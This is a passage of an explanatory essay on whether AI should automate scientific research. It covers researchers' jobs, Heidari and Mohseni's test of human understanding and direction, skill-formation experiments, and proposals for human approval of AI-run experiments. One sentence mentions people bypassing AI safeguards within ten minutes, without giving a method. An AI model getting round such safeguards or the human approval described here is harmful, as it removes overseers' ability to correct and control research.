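| 90% | 100 times | 53% |
| 90% | 10,000 times | 92% |
| 99% | 100 times | 9% |

In this example, machines displace the most people when they are barely worth using. Once they become very cheap, the laboratory spends little on them and can hire more people for the remaining tenth of the work. But if the machines can later do most of that tenth too, the jobs disappear again.

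In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), labour's share of income eventually rises to 100% if people always do a small set of essential tasks, whereas in Restrepo's model it falls to zero. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output per person looks much the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything, so it may be a long time before anyone can tell from growth figures whether they will. The simulations are very preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how much of the economy had been automated in the past.

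The forecasts of slow change also rely heavily on such bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti expect faster automation to raise output by only 4% by 2040. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and output rises by 19%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' expectations to this emphasis on bottlenecks. Past automation is a poor guide if AI proves unusually good at removing bottlenecks.

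### Research tasks that might stay scarce

A bottleneck keeps researchers in work only if their labour is what is scarce. Physical experiments are the best example for now, and structural biologists kept running them after AlphaFold. But the work may suit a technician who is good with delicate equipment more than a theorist, and better robots could take it over.

Trials with patients are a much tighter bottleneck, but most of the delay doesn't create paid work. If a trial has to follow patients for five years to see whether a cancer returns, hiring more scientists won't shorten it. Nurses and doctors still have to look after the patients, and more drug candidates would mean more of that work if enough people volunteered. Aghion and colleagues similarly argue that natural laws can limit progress even when a superintelligent machine does all the thinking.

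Legal responsibility depends on people's rules rather than on what machines can do. Journal editors already want a human author who can answer for a paper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that people will be missed, because somebody has to set the direction, verify results and take on liability. These jobs could last as long as the law or customers require them, but there may not be many. If machines ran a million projects a year and one person could responsibly sign for 200, the world would need 5,000 signatories, or 100,000 if each could sign for only ten.

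Choosing the question may not take many people either. Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people must still decide "what hypothesis to test". But one person can make that decision for a great many machines, as in the automated laboratory that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki imagines.

Companies might not pay for human research even when they need it. Aghion and colleagues consider innovations in which a machine does the first step and a person has to do the second. If machines speed up the first step enough, each new product replaces the last almost immediately, and a company has no time to earn back what it spent on the person. In the extreme case, private investment in human research falls to zero and innovation stops.

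### Buyers who want work done by a person

The price of compute can't limit a researcher's pay if the buyer wants a person to do the work. Restrepo thinks enough compute could overcome most such preferences, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman one were always available. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, since people pay to watch human struggle and achievement. Chess prizes are a similar example.

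Such demand can survive and still be small. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Research also has a much smaller audience than sport. If a million people each paid $50 a year for research done by people, the $50 million would support 500 researchers at $100,000 each. Supporting 100,000 researchers would take 200 million subscribers. On these assumed figures, subscriptions would probably provide a living for some good lecturers and writers, but not for a whole profession.

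Universities could pay more people to do research if students wanted to learn from researchers. But the students would be paying mainly for the teaching, and might accept a teacher who did no research.

### Public money for human understanding

A government that only wants a proof or a drug chooses between people and compute like any other buyer. The limit on pay stops applying only if the government wants people to understand the results, because a machine can't do the understanding for them.

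This exception could be much larger than private demand. Benjamin Jones puts research and development at about 3% of the economy. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, that is $900 billion a year. Setting aside 1% of that spending for human understanding would provide $9 billion, enough for 60,000 posts at $150,000 each, including overheads. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same share could fund 600,000 posts at the same cost. Pay for these posts could also rise with national income, unlike wages in Restrepo's model.

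Whether a government would spend the money this way is a political question. It could fund almost no posts, since even in mathematics funders have mostly paid for theorems.

People could also do research without being paid for it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that once people's basic needs are met, they may look for work that lets them create and learn. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or sharing the returns from compute as if compute were a public resource. With such an income, a mathematician could spend years on a problem without persuading an employer that the answer was worth buying, though a biologist would still need somebody to pay for the laboratory.

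## Whether research should stay under human direction

A government could pay people to do research that machines do better, but taxpayers would want to know why. One possible reason is that researchers would otherwise lose work they love.

### The protest at NeurIPS

In *Please, don't automate science!*, Julian Togelius (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, describes attending a panel at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 about replacing people at every level of the scientific process. He stood up and told the panellists that what they were doing was evil. The room was full of researchers, most of them young, who were there because they loved research, and he asked why anyone would want to take it away from them.

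One panellist asked Togelius whether he would really prefer the joy of doing science to a cure for cancer. He answered that people will cure cancer eventually, and that a faster cure isn't worth it "if that means we can never do science again".

Togelius, who works on the kind of AI that others use to automate science, accepts "weak" automation, in which people keep important roles, but opposes "strong" automation, which makes them redundant. A panellist suggested that people could still do science as a hobby, as they play chess. Togelius loves games but doesn't think playing them is as meaningful as adding to human knowledge.

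This is not convincing as a defence of scientists' job satisfaction. Most people never get to do research, and someone with cancer has little reason to wait longer for a cure so that scientists can enjoy finding it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that AI is the only feasible way to make science productive enough to deal with problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. Ross King, who helped create Adam, a robot that made new discoveries about yeast by forming hypotheses and testing them in a laboratory, accepts that AI could also concentrate scientific power and automate error.

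Togelius's better argument is that people should be in charge of their own progress, which matters to everyone, not just scientists. But he doesn't explain why people would have to do research to stay in charge of it.

### Why people might need to understand the results

Hoda Heidari, a machine learning researcher, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University, offer an explanation in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. They make no assumption about whether AI shares people's goals.

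They argue that one indispensable aim of science is *durable collective human understanding*, a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, which its members show by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. It is collective because no single person has to understand everything, as long as the understanding is spread among people who can check each other. It is durable if each generation passes the ability on to the next. The community must also be able to carry on without depending completely on one AI system.

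Suppose an AI system supplies a vaccine that works, but nobody knows why it works. People should use it, but if the virus then changes and the system is no longer available, nobody will know how to adapt the vaccine.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting people to understand:

- Understanding is valuable in itself, beyond the knowledge it produces.
- People who understand a result can anticipate and correct failures, including failures of the AI. A system that has been accurate so far may not be accurate in a new area, and checking it requires something that doesn't rest wholly on the system itself.
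- A society can govern itself only if it can decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

The argument about correcting failures is the easiest to weigh against lives lost to delay, because both concern preventing harm. But Heidari and Mohseni concede that this argument would matter less if people could verify that AI was reliable and pursued human goals. The case for human direction would then depend mainly on self-government and the value of understanding for its own sake, which are much harder to weigh against lives lost.

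They turn the argument into a two-part test for handing a task to AI:

- Human understanding: the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- Human direction: accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Public institutions and the people affected decide on the goals and uses of research, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

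### One project under the test

Suppose a university group wants to know why some bacteria survive an antibiotic that should kill them. The details below are invented, but the division of work follows Heidari and Mohseni's recommendations.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Ranks 200 possible explanations | The head of the group chooses one, that the bacteria pump the drug out, and answers for the choice |
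| Method | Suggests switching off the gene for the pump | A doctoral student looks for a method herself first; the group adopts the suggestion only once it can judge whether it fits |
| Experiment | Runs 1,000 cultures with a robot | The student grows cultures by hand until she is competent |
| Checking | Reruns the analysis, fixes a mislabelled axis and finds two swapped samples | The student works out how the swap changed the result |
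| Interpretation | Suggests other readings of the data | The group forms its own view first, and a named author answers for the conclusion |
| Writing | Polishes the text | The student sets out the argument first and can defend every claim |
| Peer review | Checks the statistics, code and references | A referee whose name the editor knows judges the central argument |

A robot can run most of a biologist's cultures because the biologist doesn't need to fill every dish to understand the experiment. An anthropologist who spends a year living with the people they study could delegate much less, because they do their research through their relationships with those people.

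Because nobody can see whether the group formed its own view before it asked the AI, Heidari and Mohseni rely on things other people can check. An examiner can ask a student to analyse data live, and a referee can ask authors to justify a step. Whether the student or authors can defend the work without AI matters more than whether they used it.

Heidari wrote the paper's thesis, outline and first draft without AI, but discloses that the wording of the definition and the two-part test began as suggestions from Claude, which also identified four of the main objections. Under the paper's own rules, this is acceptable if the two researchers understand and can defend what they adopted.

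A problem with the test is that it applies to the whole community, while individual laboratories make the decisions. If one laboratory stops doing its own statistics, the community loses almost nothing, because hundreds of others can still do theirs. Every laboratory could reason this way until none had the skill. Requiring every doctoral student to show the skill in an examination would help.

### Labels for results nobody can explain

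Even if researchers understand their own work, AI may produce verified results much faster than people can explain them. Heidari and Mohseni want papers to label AI-found results as verified or understood, depending on whether anyone can explain why they hold. The Riemann proof illustrates this distinction. Authors who relied on an unexplained result would also have to say so, as Axiom Math would have had to when it extended the Riemann proof in November.

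Krenn and Champion give an example from physics. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than earlier designs. They could calculate what the detectors would do, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why the designs worked. With a label, other physicists would know they were borrowing a design whose underlying principle was unknown.

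Under Heidari and Mohseni's proposal, funders would pay people to explain such results. The most urgent would be results whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, that many other findings depend on, or that affect decisions about the direction of research. Two labels are rather crude, though. Levent Alpöge understands only part of his proof, so a list of the steps nobody can explain would be more useful than a single label.

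Doctors could use a treatment that had passed clinical trials even if no one could yet explain how it worked. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without that understanding.

Heidari and Mohseni also propose an exception for research too urgent to wait for people to understand it, for example if AI could save many lives by handling the investigation and interpretation alone. People would still direct the research, and the exception would have four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose the exception, and explaining the results must get priority later.

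It is difficult to decide what counts as exceptional. If cancer qualifies, so does a large part of medical research, and the exception could become the norm. If it doesn't, cancer patients would have to accept a delay. A democratic decision could also take too long in an epidemic, unless a legislature agreed in advance which emergencies would qualify.

### Five objections

Heidari and Mohseni's weakest answer is to the objection that slower research would let people die. They reply that patients can have a treatment before anyone understands it, that using things nobody understands has drawbacks of its own, and that humanity's survival may depend on people being able to repair or replace the systems they rely on. They also allow an exception for urgent cases. But a treatment can be used early only if someone has already found it. Suppose machines alone would find one in two years, and a team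 that stops to understand each step would need three. If the treatment saves 20,000 lives a year, the extra year means 20,000 more deaths, which labelling the drug afterward would not prevent.

They concede that money spent on explaining results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. They think their three reasons justify this cost, but they don't say how large it could be before it stopped being worthwhile, and I can't see how to get a limit from their argument.

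Heidari and Mohseni's reply on whether AI could join the scientific community is also weak. If an AI system can explain and criticise claims, its understanding might count as part of the community's. They answer that this would not be *human* understanding, which is true but close to assuming the conclusion. Their better argument is that people lose control of a world only machines understand. This would be less worrying if the machines could teach. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, set exercises and track what its students had learned. People could then learn about a result when they needed to, provided they still knew enough to follow the lesson.

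Scientists already rely on experts whose work they can't check, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on AI is different. With a human expert, a person still understands the work, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. This argument is good if the aim is for people to understand, but it doesn't show that an AI system with an excellent record is less safe to rely on than an expert.

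Suppose an AI system knew people's values perfectly and could choose the research questions they would want. Heidari and Mohseni compare this with predicting an election. Even a perfect prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. By contrast, *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an essay in The Transmitter, predicts that people will steer research only until AI knows better than they do which questions they want answered.

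The election comparison is persuasive for large decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer and how much on malaria. It is less persuasive as a defence of current practice, since officials and executives make most of these decisions with little input from patients. Heidari and Mohseni admit this and would welcome AI that helped gather the public's preferences, as long as people kept the authority to reject its proposals.

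The remaining objection is that scientists lose understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when researchers stopped doing such work, other people, such as the software's makers, usually still understood it. Even in the 1970s computer proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, people had designed the overall strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. AI can take over a whole piece of research, including the checking, without anyone understanding it. This is a real difference, but researchers in each field still have to decide how much loss of understanding to accept.

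### The experiment on learning with AI

The argument depends partly on whether people who use AI still learn the skills they need to check it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none had used before. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

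The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.010). The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think that solving those errors unaided helped people learn.

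They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
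| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have done better because they were keener to learn. The session took about an hour, and the programmers received a flat fee for learning something they didn't need for their jobs. A newer agent that does everything by itself might reduce learning further, as Shen and Tamkin expect, or it might explain things better than GPT-4o did.

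Other experiments have found conflicting average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. It also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance. In both cases, people did better when they asked for explanations or hints than when they asked for finished text or solutions.

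Heidari and Mohseni cite Shen and Tamkin's result to argue that new researchers should do the skill-building parts of their work without AI until they are competent. The combined evidence better supports a milder rule, that students should not ask AI for finished answers. The two rules may differ little in practice, since Heidari and Mohseni do not object to AI as a tutor. None of these experiments followed researchers for the years it takes to learn to run a laboratory or judge a proof.

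Training and examinations can preserve skills only if students enrol. Tomašev and colleagues expect human scientists to become principals who take responsibility for what their AI agents do, and ask where the expertise for this will come from if automation puts people off advanced degrees.

### Proposals for more automation and less

Some arguments for keeping people in charge depend on AI's weaknesses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends AI that works with scientists, citing a controlled study in which people and AI together produced the best work and quality fell under full automation. The paper notes that people are biased too, but that other scientists criticise and replicate their work. A second AI system may not provide the same correction, because different models tend to give similar answers. These are good reasons for caution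 now, but better and more varied models could remove them.

Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University, who proposed "AI in the loop" in Newsday, wants AI tools without autonomy. He doubts that safeguards would be enough, citing an investigation in which people bypassed some in less than ten minutes. He also expects AI developers to benefit most from autonomous research. On climate change, he argues that people already know what to do and need better policies more than new findings. He may be right about climate change, but that argument doesn't apply to a disease that has no treatment.

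*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* argues that discoveries have value only because people judge them worth having. Better AI would not weaken this argument. It supports letting people choose the questions, but it has little bearing on who should do the rest of the work.

Jimenez and colleagues would allow much more automation than Hosseini, within reformed institutions. They think AI is superb at exploring what existing ideas make possible, work that they say may account for the overwhelming majority of papers, while people at their best invent new ways of framing a problem. As a starting point, they suggest that a person should explicitly authorise every physical experiment an AI system initiates, every irreversible intervention and every release of an agent that can modify itself, and that each approval should be recorded. A laboratory whose robot starts a new batch each midnight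 unless someone cancels it would instead need someone to approve each batch, though that person could still do so without reviewing it.

Krenn and Champion go further. They want to build artificial scientists that can explore independently, while people set the broad directions and allocate resources. This could meet the part of Heidari and Mohseni's test that requires people to direct research, but fail the part that requires them to understand it. Krenn and Champion recognize this problem and ask what would motivate people to understand the universe once they had gone from explorers to students.

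These writers disagree partly about facts, such as how good AI will become, and partly about why people should have a role in research. The Transmitter's essay gives people a role for as long as they do it better than AI or readers trust them more. Heidari and Mohseni think people have a right to decide what research is for, even if a machine would decide well, so they would still disagree with the essay if they agreed with it on every forecast.

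### Companies outside the test

Heidari and Mohseni address their recommendations to researchers and to the institutions that train, fund and evaluate them. A university, for example, can fail a student who can't explain her thesis. Heidari and Mohseni admit that AI companies are not bound in the same way, so following the recommendations would not be enough to keep research under human direction.

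Outsiders can still use their principle to judge a company. They approve of releasing results openly with proofs that a computer can check, and of paying for people to understand the results, but they disapprove of releasing results faster than others can examine them. OpenAI's October release included some of what they approve of and some of what they disapprove of.

The direction part of the test also requires more than having people at a company set its research priorities, as they do at OpenAI. Heidari and Mohseni want the public and its institutions to have authority over research goals and uses. Direction by a chief executive who answers mainly to investors doesn't meet that standard, even if a person approves every experiment.

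Legislators could do more. In a later post, *Making AI Political*, Togelius suggests laws that require human decision-makers in certain roles and hold them responsible for the outcome, perhaps with licences to ensure that they understand what they oversee. A court could establish who approved a project and whether that person had the power to refuse, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a whole scientific community understood the result.

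Companies need approval from drug regulators to sell a medicine, so regulators could require a company to say whether anyone can explain how its drug works, and to pay for further study if nobody can. Refusing approval until someone found the explanation would be a mistake, since it would keep useful drugs from patients. Governments could put similar conditions in research contracts. Jimenez and colleagues want laboratories that run experiments for customers to adopt their authorisation rule. A company with its own money and robots could avoid both the contract conditions and the rule.

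Mathematics and AI research are the hardest fields to regulate, because a company can do the work on its own computers and use the results without approval from a regulator, funder or journal. Only a law would apply to this work directly, and companies might respond to a national law by moving the work to a data centre abroad.
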